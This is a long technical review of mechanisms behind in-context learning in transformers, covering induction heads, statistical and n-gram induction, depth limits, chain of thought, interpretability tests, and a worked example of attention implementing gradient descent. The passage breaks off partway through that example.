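# How transformers learn in context: induction heads, learned algorithms, chain of thought and layer-by-layer inference

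## What is in-context learning, and which parts of a transformer could do it?

A trained language model learns in context when it uses examples or earlier text in its prompt to get better at a task, while its weights stay the same. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) opens with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model completes with "dog". The two finished pairs are the examples and "chien" is the query. The prompt contains no instruction to translate, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. If the pairs had been "maison → MAISON, chat → CHAT", the sensible answer to the same query would have been "CHIEN".

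The weights are the numbers set by training, billions of them in a large model, and they stay the same when the model reads a prompt. The activations, the vectors the network computes between input and output, change from prompt to prompt. If the model is then given an unrelated prompt, no trace of the French words remains. Whatever the model has learned about the task from the prompt must therefore be in the activations, and explaining in-context learning means identifying which computations put it there and which ones use it. Fine-tuning, the older way of adapting a model to a task, changes the weights and typically needs thousands of labelled examples.

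The current use of the term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The paper describes two loops. In the outer loop, training on a large body of text slowly adjusts the weights. The inner loop, which the paper calls in-context learning, happens within a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. The paper compares "few-shot" prompts, usually with 10 to 100 examples, with "one-shot" prompts and with "zero-shot" prompts that contain only an instruction. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

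Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training. The translation prompt shows why the question is hard. A model trained on the web has already seen a lot of French and English, so the two word pairs may only indicate which existing ability to use.

### Three phenomena under one name

The most familiar measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right output when its prompt contains some examples of a task followed by a query. This is what most people mean by "in-context learning".

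Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, instead measured how much better a language model predicts tokens (words or pieces of words) later in a text than earlier ones. A model's loss on a token is higher when it gave that token a lower probability. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on, because the model has more earlier text to predict from. Olsson and colleagues took the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the average losses were 2.5 and 3.0, the score would be −0.5, and a more negative score means more benefit from context. This measure is attractive because it requires no choice of tasks, but they acknowledge that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. A recurring surname, a settled topic and a list in a regular format all lower the loss on later tokens.

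Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) see that breadth as a virtue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They count any sequence task in which context non-trivially lowers the loss. This puts few-shot translation on the same spectrum as following an instruction or working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy too big for a suitcase. Few-shot prompts become a narrow special case in which every input-output pair follows the same relation. *Nested Learning* (2025) makes the related complaint that Brown and colleagues' definition fitted any language model, but later formal work narrowed it to transformers trained to predict the next token.

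Garg and colleagues studied a third phenomenon, without using text. For each prompt they drew a random vector *w* of 20 numbers, drew random inputs *x*, and computed each output as the product *w*·*x*. A small transformer (12 layers, 9.5 million weights), trained from scratch on such prompts, had to predict the output for a new *x*. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples, the fewest that can determine 20 unknowns, and 0.0006 with 40. It was trained on 32 million different vectors *w*, but picking the best of those for each prompt would still have left an error of about 0.2. The network was therefore computing something close to a fit of the new data. In this artificial setting, recognition of a stored task is not enough to explain the result, which answers the question Brown and colleagues left open.

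The evidence suggests that these are not three views of a single ability. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled selected components in 12 language models and tracked both few-shot accuracy and the fall in loss. The components that mattered most for few-shot accuracy had little influence on the fall in loss. In all but the smaller models, the components that mattered more for the fall in loss also did little for few-shot accuracy, so a mechanism that accounts for one measure may contribute little to the other.

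Results on synthetic functions may not carry over to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that experiments like Garg's train a network on the same family of tasks they test, using prompts that always consist of input-output pairs followed by a query. Language models train on ordinary text, which has no such fixed form, and their few-shot ability appears as a by-product. A proof that some setting of the weights would carry out a given algorithm is even weaker evidence, since training on text may never reach that setting. The evidence from synthetic functions is also mixed. Garg and colleagues found their model fairly robust when test prompts differed from training prompts, but *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites later experiments in which transformers trained for the same kind of regression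 failed when the prompts shifted, which suggests that they relied more on the training distribution than on a general algorithm.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, 12,288 numbers long in the case of GPT-3. From then on every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and a stack of layers updates it. Each layer consists of attention followed by a feedforward block (papers often call the latter an MLP), and both add their output to what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ computes

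h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ stands for the residual stream after layer ℓ. Because everything is added, the final vector at a position equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the attention and feedforward blocks. That additive structure is what allows researchers to remove or replace one contribution and leave the rest alone. At the end of the stack a last matrix turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

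Attention moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update position *t*, the head scores each position *s* by taking the dot product of the query vector at *t* with the key vector at *s* and dividing by a constant. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at *t*. The query and key vectors therefore determine how much the head draws from each position, while the value vectors determine what information it moves. In the usual kind of language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

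A feedforward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, usually giving it many more dimensions, then applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues associate these blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts.

The model must produce "dog" at the last position of the translation prompt, but "maison" and "house" appear several positions earlier. Only attention can carry information about them to the last position, so any account of in-context learning must include it. A feedforward block might well store the fact that "chien" corresponds to "dog", but it cannot compare two examples until attention has brought information about both to the same position. Researchers have accordingly proposed attention heads that find an earlier occurrence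 of the current token and copy what followed it (induction heads), internal vectors that summarise the task shown by the examples (function vectors), and attention layers that run a learning algorithm on the examples. Much of the theory concerns linear attention, a variant without the softmax. Removing the softmax makes the algebra tractable, but the theorems then describe models that differ somewhat from the ones people use.

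### Why depth is limited, and what written steps add

Heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream, so none of them can use another's output. An operation that needs the result of another must therefore happen in a later layer. Induction heads, for example, depend on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads occur in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one.

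The number of layers thus caps the number of successive operations in a forward pass. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it performs 96 rounds of attention, each followed by a feedforward block, before predicting the next token. More heads, wider vectors or a longer prompt let the network do more work in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. A calculation with several hundred dependent steps won't fit into one pass unless the network can restructure it to do more in parallel.

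Chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps written out as text or tokens before the answer, raises the cap on how many layer computations can each build on the last. Without it, information can only move up through the layers. Attention at layer 61 can read layer 60's output at earlier positions, but nothing computed at layer 60 can reach layer 1. A written token can carry information back to layer 1, because it joins the input and the whole network runs again to produce the next token. A 96-layer model that writes ten tokens before its answer can therefore carry out up to 11 × 96 = 1,056 dependent layer computations instead of 96. Whether a given model actually uses its written steps to compute the answer has to be tested.

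The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes two common ways to get a model to write such steps. One is to put worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, the intermediate reasoning and the answer. This is a case of in-context learning in which the examples show how to proceed as well as what to produce. The other is to add a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

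### Four versions of the layer-by-layer claim

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so in one sense its inference trivially proceeds layer by layer. The claim is interesting only with an account of what successive layers contribute. Researchers have given at least four different accounts, which are easy to confuse because each can be described as "the model does X one layer at a time".

**Steps of an algorithm.** von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, propose that each layer performs one step of a learning procedure. Gradient descent starts from a guess *W* at the function that links inputs to outputs, measures the errors on the *N* examples, and shifts the guess a little in the direction that reduces them:

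ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Here η sets the size of the shift. Von Oswald and colleagues give weights for a single linear attention layer that make it change the tokens exactly as one such step would. The layer changes each output *yᵢ* in the residual stream by the amount that the shift would have caused, without storing a new *W*. On this view *K* layers correspond to *K* steps, so error should fall with depth as it falls with the number of steps, and every layer should do the same kind of computation.

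**Successive subtasks.** *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies composite tasks, which apply simpler functions one after another. A prompt might show words turned into their capitalised antonyms, so that "fast" should give "Slow", without showing the intermediate "slow". If layers handle subtasks in turn, "slow" should become readable in the middle layers and then give way to "Slow". The model should also learn the rules from the examples in turn. If all attention to the examples is blocked from some middle layer onwards, it should answer "slow", because it has extracted the rule about antonyms but not yet the one about capitals. Yang and colleagues say the process would instead be monolithic if the model went straight from useless answers to the correct final one as the blocking started at later and later layers.

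In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generate sequences from a tree. The root symbol produces two symbols, each of these produces two more, and so on for four generations. The transformer sees only the final 16 symbols. Recovering a hidden symbol means combining neighbours into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on up the tree. If each layer resolves one level, attention should span wider blocks in later layers, and a token's grandparent should become readable from the token's vector about one layer after its parent does.

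This version differs somewhat from the others because the rules by which symbols produce symbols are the same in every sequence. The network can store those rules in its weights and only has to infer the hidden symbols from the context. This is in-context learning in Lampinen's broad sense, but the network doesn't learn a new task from any sequence.

**Narrowing down the task.** *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) describes a model that has to infer a latent variable, a hidden quantity that determines which task the examples follow. In this account, each layer pools a limited amount of information about the variable from all the examples and adds the result to a running summary, which then governs what the next layer extracts. For example, an early layer might establish that the prompt shows translation, and a later layer might use that to extract whatever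 distinguishes French from Spanish. This example is not from the paper, which works with linear regression.

The theory predicts that when shallow and deep networks can gather the same total amount of information from the examples, depth helps only if the result of one layer changes what the next layer should measure. If the possible tasks follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the best set of measurements is the same whatever the early ones reveal, so one layer does as well as many. If the tasks branch like a tree, an early measurement shows which branch to examine next, so several layers should do better than one.

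Some of these versions can be true at once. A network that took gradient steps would also, in a loose sense, be narrowing down the task. But plain gradient descent applies the same rule at every step, while Raj and Reddy's network chooses its next measurement based on the last. An experiment could distinguish the two by altering the running summary halfway through the layers. Both Garnier-Brun's and Raj and Reddy's papers describe hierarchies, but Garnier-Brun's tree represents how the symbols in one sequence are related, while Raj and Reddy's represents how the possible tasks are related, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Yang's proposal concerns tasks with several parts, and it could be true of a model that identified each part in a single step.

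### How researchers test what a layer does

Four kinds of test recur in this literature, two that read the activations and two that interfere with them.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the hidden parent of a symbol, from the activations at a given layer. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that a vector can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from simpler information in the activations, which is a particular problem for claims about the layer at which something first appears. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compare probes of the same design, trained on the same data,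 across layers, so that a difference in accuracy reflects the layers and not the probes.

Decoding intermediate layers into words requires no labelled data. The logit lens, which Yang and colleagues use, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token probabilities, as though the network had stopped there. If "slow" ranks high at a middle layer and "Slow" at a later one, that suggests the model performs successive subtasks, but again it doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information. Finding nothing is even weaker evidence, because a middle layer may hold information in a form that this matrix cannot translate. Some newer methods insert the vector into a second prompt and let the language model put its content into words, but the model was never trained on such insertions and may distort what it receives.

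Ablation means disabling a component and measuring what the model can no longer do. Setting a head's output to zero can give the rest of the network inputs unlike any in training, so Yin and Steinhardt replace the output with its average. Yang and colleagues ablate a whole pathway by blocking attention to the examples from a given layer upwards. A drop in performance is evidence that the component contributed, but the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it didn't, since other components may do the same job or take it over.

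A drop in accuracy after removing a component can be misleading if the component plays two roles. Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing the heads with the strongest induction behaviour reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But some of those heads also helped carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the 2% of heads most involved in function vectors, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights.

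Patching takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another. Yang and colleagues average the residual stream over many prompts of the "fast → Slow" kind and insert the average into a prompt that contains a word and no examples. If the model now produces antonyms, the inserted vector was enough to convey that rule. Raj and Reddy include a similar test in their definition of a function vector, which requires that moving the vector from one context to another makes the model answer new queries according to the first context. For claims about what a layer does, patching is the most informative of the four tests, because it can show how a particular vector changes the output. But the result depends on which layer, position and component the experimenter chooses, and a vector that produces a behaviour when inserted may not be the one the model normally relies on.

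## How do induction heads work, and how much in-context learning do they explain?

Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so they complete A B … A with B. Olsson and colleagues show this on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursleys" recurs. Their model receives the name as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The token "leys" is hard to predict the first time, but after that the model can copy it from an earlier mention.

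### The circuit, and why it needs two layers

Suppose the tokens "urs" and "leys" are at positions 10 and 11, and the model has just read "urs" again at position 50. Two heads in different layers together predict "leys" as the next token.

First, at each position, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at position 11 then encodes both its own token, "leys", and the one before it, "urs".

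The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 50, its query vector comes from the current token, "urs". Its key vector at each earlier position comes from the record of the preceding token, so the dot product is largest at position 11 and the softmax puts most of the attention there. The value vector carries the token at that position, and the head's output raises the probability of "leys". Because the head compares tokens rather than using stored pairs, it also works on strings of random tokens that never occurred in training.

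Researchers call it "composition" when one head uses another's output this way. The earlier head's output can feed into the later head's query, key or value vectors. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues analyzed, induction heads depend mainly on composition through the key vectors. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of a version that works through the query vectors. In this version, the earlier head finds the previous "urs" and copies its position, 10, to position 50. The induction head then adds one to that position and attends to position 11.

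Either way, one head has to finish before the other can start. In the first layer, the key vector at position 11 can encode only "leys" and its position, so a head at position 50 cannot use it to detect that "urs" came just before. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer, one-head model can do the task only if its vectors are exponentially larger than those of a two-layer model.

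Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head uses a trainable mixture of the key vectors at a position and at the one before it:

k′ⱼ = a·kⱼ + (1 − a)·kⱼ₋₁

The mixture in smeared keys supplies information about the preceding token without an earlier head. One-layer models normally gain little from a longer context, but with smeared keys they developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual. So the ordinary circuit needs its extra layer to supply that information about the preceding token.

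The two-head induction circuit is the simplest case of layers working in order. Its heads do different jobs, unlike the layers in von Oswald's proposal, which all repeat the same gradient step. We can't infer from this circuit how the other layers of a deep model divide up their work.

### The case that Olsson and colleagues made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. The head must attend to the token that came next the first time (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the usual score for prefix matching. For a string of *s* tokens it is

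score = (1/(s − 1)) Σᵢ A(s + i, i + 1)

where A(p, q) is the attention that position *p* pays to position *q*, and *i* runs from 1 to *s* − 1. A head that always attends to exactly the right place scores 1. Many later studies use this score alone and skip the test for copying.

Using this definition, Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at successive points in training. They measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this fall was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training, whatever the model's size. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction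 heads appeared during the same period of training, when the training curve also has a small bump.

They concluded that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models, and offered six lines of evidence. The table gives their ratings of how well each line supports that claim. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Line of evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with feedforward blocks | Large models |
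|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the benefit from context appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys shift both at once | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces the benefit | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Some of the heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
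| The known mechanism ought to help prediction | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models behave like small ones | – | – | Analogy |

The strongest evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning comes from ablations. Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, and almost all of the benefit from context disappeared. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, so the claim about those models rests on correlation and on their resemblance to the small ones.

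The details of the correlation suggest that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. After the abrupt change, the model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head should cause exactly that mistake. But Olsson and colleagues point out that the change might occur when a model becomes able to compose heads at all. Other mechanisms would then appear at the same time as induction heads, and some of them could account for much of the in-context learning. For the large models, they had only about 15 snapshots from the whole of training, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence.

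Few-shot tasks rarely repeat text exactly, so it matters whether induction heads can also match text that is merely similar. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies random strings but also, when given the same sentence in English, French and German, attends to the word in an earlier language whose translation comes next. Another head handled lines such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* and B\* resemble A and B. These cases are hand-picked and don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

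### From copying to counting

Literal copying isn't enough when several different tokens have followed the same token. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such data. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the current token fixes the probabilities of the next one. They drew new probabilities for every sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the context.

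In the sequence A B A C A B C A, the first three As are followed by B, C and B. An induction head at the last A matches the positions of these three successors equally well, so each gets a third of its attention. The head's output is the weighted sum of their value vectors, two thirds B and one third C. Because attention weights always add up to 1, the head produces frequencies without a separate step for counting or dividing. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

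The best estimate is slightly different, because three observations are few and A might still follow A. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

P(next = j) = (cⱼ + 1) / (N + k)

where cⱼ is how often *j* has followed the current token, *N* is the number of successors seen so far, and *k* is the number of possible tokens. Here *N* and *k* are both 3, which gives 1/6 for A, 3/6 for B and 2/6 for C. A model that looked only at how common each token is would get this badly wrong. Half the tokens in the sequence are As, so it would favour the least likely successor.

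Edelman and colleagues' two-layer models came close to the best possible predictions, which one-layer models never did. The two-layer models' attention patterns matched the induction-head circuit, with the first layer attending one token back and the second attending to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

### Longer and variable contexts

In language, the next token depends on more than the current one. If it depends on the last *n* tokens, the head must find earlier places where all *n* match. The first constructions used more layers for longer patterns. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves that attention-only models can do this by composing induction heads over roughly log₂ *n* layers, or about four for a pattern of 16 tokens. It also gives a three-layer construction that works for any *n* by using feedforward blocks. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reduces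 this to two layers with one head each.

One version of the two-layer construction has two heads in the first layer. The first head packs the last *n* tokens, including the current one, into a single vector by adding them with weights proportional to 1, 3, 9 and so on, so that different contexts give different sums. The other does the same for the *n* tokens before the current one. The head in the second layer compares the first head's sum at the end of the sequence with the other head's sum at every earlier position. Longer patterns require the network to store its numbers more precisely. These proofs show that suitable weights exist. On training, *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves only that gradient descent finds a simplified version of the circuit when *n* is 1. The results still show that a task may need fewer layers than a known construction uses.

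Long contexts cause a statistical problem as well. With 5 possible tokens there are 25 contexts of length two and 3,125 of length five, so a short sequence may contain no exact match at all. Older language models based on counting *n*-grams (runs of *n* tokens) dealt with this by mixing in counts for shorter contexts. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that the induction circuit can do the same. In their two-layer construction, each earlier position *s* gets a weight that depends on oₛ, the number of places in which its context agrees with the current one. With the same strength β for every place, the prediction for token *j* is

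P(j) = [e^κ/k + Σ e^(β·oₛ) over positions s that hold j] / [e^κ + Σ e^(β·oₛ) over all s]

Suppose, leaving κ aside for now, that the context is two tokens long, one earlier position matches all of it and holds B, and ten others each match half of it and hold C. With β = 5, the full match counts about 148 times as much as a half match, and B gets 94% of the probability. With β = 2, it counts only about 7 times as much, and C gets 58%. If there is no full match, the half matches determine the prediction without any special rule.

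The κ term comes from a marker that many models place at the start of every sequence. The head can always send a fixed share of its attention to this marker, which adds the same small amount to every token's count. This is how a network can produce the "+1" in Edelman's formula.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers and found both mechanisms. When each context had its own unrelated probabilities, the trained models used the start marker and predicted almost optimally. When contexts with the same most recent token behaved alike, the models also spread attention over partial matches and beat every method that simply adds a constant to the counts. A hand-built version with two trainable numbers matched the trained models' performance. This makes the idea of a "fuzzy" induction head precise, although the partial matches here are between identical tokens. Matching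 words by meaning, as Olsson and colleagues proposed for large models, would need representations that these experiments don't contain.

The task is harder when the length of the relevant context varies, as it does in language, where one word may be enough to predict the next and another may need more context. The model then has to infer from the sequence how far back to look. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi find in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* that one-layer transformers fail at this, while transformers with two or more layers can succeed. Attention without feedforward blocks appears insufficient, unlike in the fixed-length case. Their construction that implements the optimal method exactly needs *D* + 2 layers when the longest relevant context has *D* tokens. A two-layer construction only approximates that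 method, but extra layers improved trained models only modestly.

### How the circuit forms during training

Edelman and colleagues' models at first treated all tokens as equally likely. They then predicted from how common each token was in the sequence, and their loss hardly moved for a long time. Finally, they switched quickly to counting which tokens followed each token. The intermediate solution seems to have slowed learning, because models learned much faster from data in which the overall frequency of tokens carried no information.

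One head records the preceding token, and a later head matches on that record. Neither is much use without the other, which helps to explain the sudden switch. In a simplified model, Edelman and colleagues calculate that the first training step pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens but gives the first layer no useful signal for learning to look one token back. The first layer starts to learn its part only after the second has begun to match. The evidence for this order was less clear in their full transformers.

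Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analyse the previous-token head by itself, in a single layer trained to output the token before each position. The layer can spread its attention evenly over the whole context or focus it on the preceding token. With softmax attention, the preferred pattern switches abruptly from the first to the second as the amount of training data increases, at about 300 sequences in their experiment. With linear attention, the change is gradual. Theorems about linear attention may therefore miss the abruptness of real training. However, the abrupt change in this theory occurs as the amount of data varies, whereas Olsson and colleagues tracked a single run over time.

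Şahin and colleagues add that heads in later layers may have some tendency to match prefixes before training. They took the output of layer 4 from a partly trained model, which contained a record of preceding tokens, and patched it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is still far below the score of a working induction head, but some of the heads that responded were among the strongest prefix matchers at the end of training. Singh and colleagues (2024) had earlier clamped parts of the circuit, holding them fixed during training, to see how each contributes to the abrupt change.

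### How much do they explain?

Induction heads explain much of a model's ability to repeat what is in its context, and most of the sudden improvement in Olsson's measure of in-context learning. They explain much less of few-shot learning when the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. The ablation studies and the training experiments can seem to contradict each other on this because they used different tasks.

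In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the causal test that had been missing for large models. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, they took the 3% with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average. One task was to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they had the form X H X H and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 51.5%, which is about chance. When they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, accuracy fell only to 79.7%. On ordinary language tasks, removing induction heads brought the model's few-shot accuracy close to its accuracy with no examples.

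They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of similar tokens. Accuracy on the letter task fell to 58.7%, so most of the damage came from losing the induction pattern. In a second task, the model had to label word pairs, such as a fruit and an animal, and the sampler removed examples that were too similar to the query. Removing the heads cut accuracy on this task from 99.4% to 69.4%, but blocking the pattern cut it only to 82.2%. Either the blocking missed some of the looser matches or these heads also do something else. The second explanation is plausible because Yin and Steinhardt found that some strong induction heads help carry function vectors.

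Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, report a similar result for a model with 7 billion weights that handles both text and speech. The model was given example sentences, each followed by a recording of it, and had to speak a new sentence. Removing the 50 heads with the strongest prefix matching on speech sharply reduced its ability to learn the task from the examples, while removing 50 random heads had little effect. The comparison doesn't separate heads that carry function vectors, so it has the same ambiguity.

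Removing a single head has a less consistent effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from small open models and measured how well they completed copied sequences. Performance dropped clearly in three models, but the drop was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feedforward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. Several heads may share the copying, so removing one can leave the ability largely intact.

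In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the possible answers, such as "Foo" and "Bar", appear in the prompt, so a head that attends to the right earlier label can copy it. In other few-shot tasks, the answer isn't in the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model must produce "Cairo". Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive, and investigated whether a model needs to learn copying before it can do them.

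They trained a model with a billion weights from scratch and left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the context, since an induction head could have predicted it. That removed 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the model repeated random strings with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a model trained normally. A third model, with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training signal did not cause the drop.

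The model trained without copying did nearly as well as the normal model on abstractive tasks. Over 34 of these tasks, with five examples each, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, against 20.6% for the normal model. Some of the normal model's successes came from copying an answer that appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples whose answers differed from the query's, the model trained without copying scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Both models learned to do abstractive tasks at about the same point in training, but induction heads did not suddenly appear in the model trained without copying. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the normal model. It did worse than the normal model on nearly all the tasks that require extracting an answer from the prompt.

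The experiment also shows that the sudden rise in Olsson's measure, which had made induction heads look like the source of in-context learning in general, was largely due to the arrival of copying. The normal model's benefit from context rose suddenly, as in 2022, while that of the model trained without copying declined over training. But when Şahin and colleagues calculated the measure only from tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model no longer showed a sudden rise, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

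The comparison concerns fairly weak abilities, since accuracy was low on many tasks (about 4% to 6% on word translation). The main results come from one run of each model, although two further runs and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. The training also did more than remove the reward for copying. When a token had appeared before, the loss counted only successors that had not followed it earlier, so the model could improve by avoiding the old successor. Six of this model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, though a score for prefix matching alone would have counted them as induction heads.

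A broader definition of induction would let it account for more in-context learning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word or its meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues find that these heads are responsible for tasks such as translating single words, while ordinary induction heads are needed for copying nonsense strings. Models without the ordinary heads paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Concept heads and heads that carry function vectors also formed in the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without copying, and the function-vector heads still mattered for its abstractive tasks.

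Another way to separate copying from the rest of in-context learning is to build it into the architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives models with 1.7 billion weights a dedicated component for copying from the context. These models copied random sequences better than standard models and developed fewer induction heads, 4 instead of 13 to 15 in a test with 128-token sequences. This fits the view that ordinary training produces induction heads mainly because text often repeats itself.

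## Do transformers run a learning algorithm over the examples?

An attention head that copies can only repeat what the context contains. To predict the output of an unfamiliar function at a new input, a transformer has to infer something about the function from the examples. The most literal proposal is that its layers run a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, on those examples. Small transformers trained on regression problems do seem to run an algorithm of this kind, though usually one faster than plain gradient descent. There is much less evidence that language models do.

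### The regression test bed

Most of the evidence comes from Garg and colleagues' set-up, which draws a new random function for every prompt. The network predicts each output from the input-output pairs before it, and training reduces its average squared error.

Linear functions, where y = *w*·x, are convenient because the best possible method is known to be least squares. It picks the vector *w* that fits all the examples, or the shortest such vector if there are too few examples to determine *w*. The trained transformer came close to least squares for every number of examples that Garg and colleagues tried. Two simpler methods, averaging the outputs of the nearest inputs and estimating *w* as the average of yᵢxᵢ, did far worse.

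Garg and colleagues also held the examples fixed, varied the query, and measured the direction in which the network's prediction rose fastest. With at least 20 examples, this direction matched *w* almost perfectly. With fewer, it matched the part of *w* that the examples reveal. The same training method also worked when the function to learn was a linear function with only three nonzero weights, a decision tree, or a small neural network.

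But several algorithms give the least-squares answer, so we cannot tell from accurate predictions alone which one the layers run. We also need to know which computations a layer is capable of and which of them trained layers perform.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues give a simple construction for linear attention, the variant without the softmax. Suppose that each example sits in a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ), that the query token is (x_q, 0), and that the starting guess is W = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error then gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, so the prediction for the query is

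W x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

The right-hand side has the form of linear attention. The dot product xᵢ·x_q is the score between a key vector and a query vector, yᵢ is the value, and η/N is a fixed scale. The layer's key and query matrices therefore only have to keep *x* and discard *y*, and its value matrix has to negate *y* and discard *x*. The minus sign is needed because the layer also updates the example tokens, subtracting the new *W*'s prediction from each yᵢ to leave the remaining error.

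This subtraction lets the layers be stacked, even though the network never stores *W*. Fitting a new *W* from zero to the remaining errors has the same effect as continuing from the old *W*, so the next layer can use the same weights. The query token accumulates the negative of the prediction, and the readout flips the sign back.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the true rule is to double the input, and the query is 3. Suppose also that η/N is 0.1. In the first layer, the query's scores with the two examples are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The layer adds 0.1 × (3 × −2 + 6 × −4) = −3 to the query token. The same calculation at the example tokens reduces their outputs from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2.

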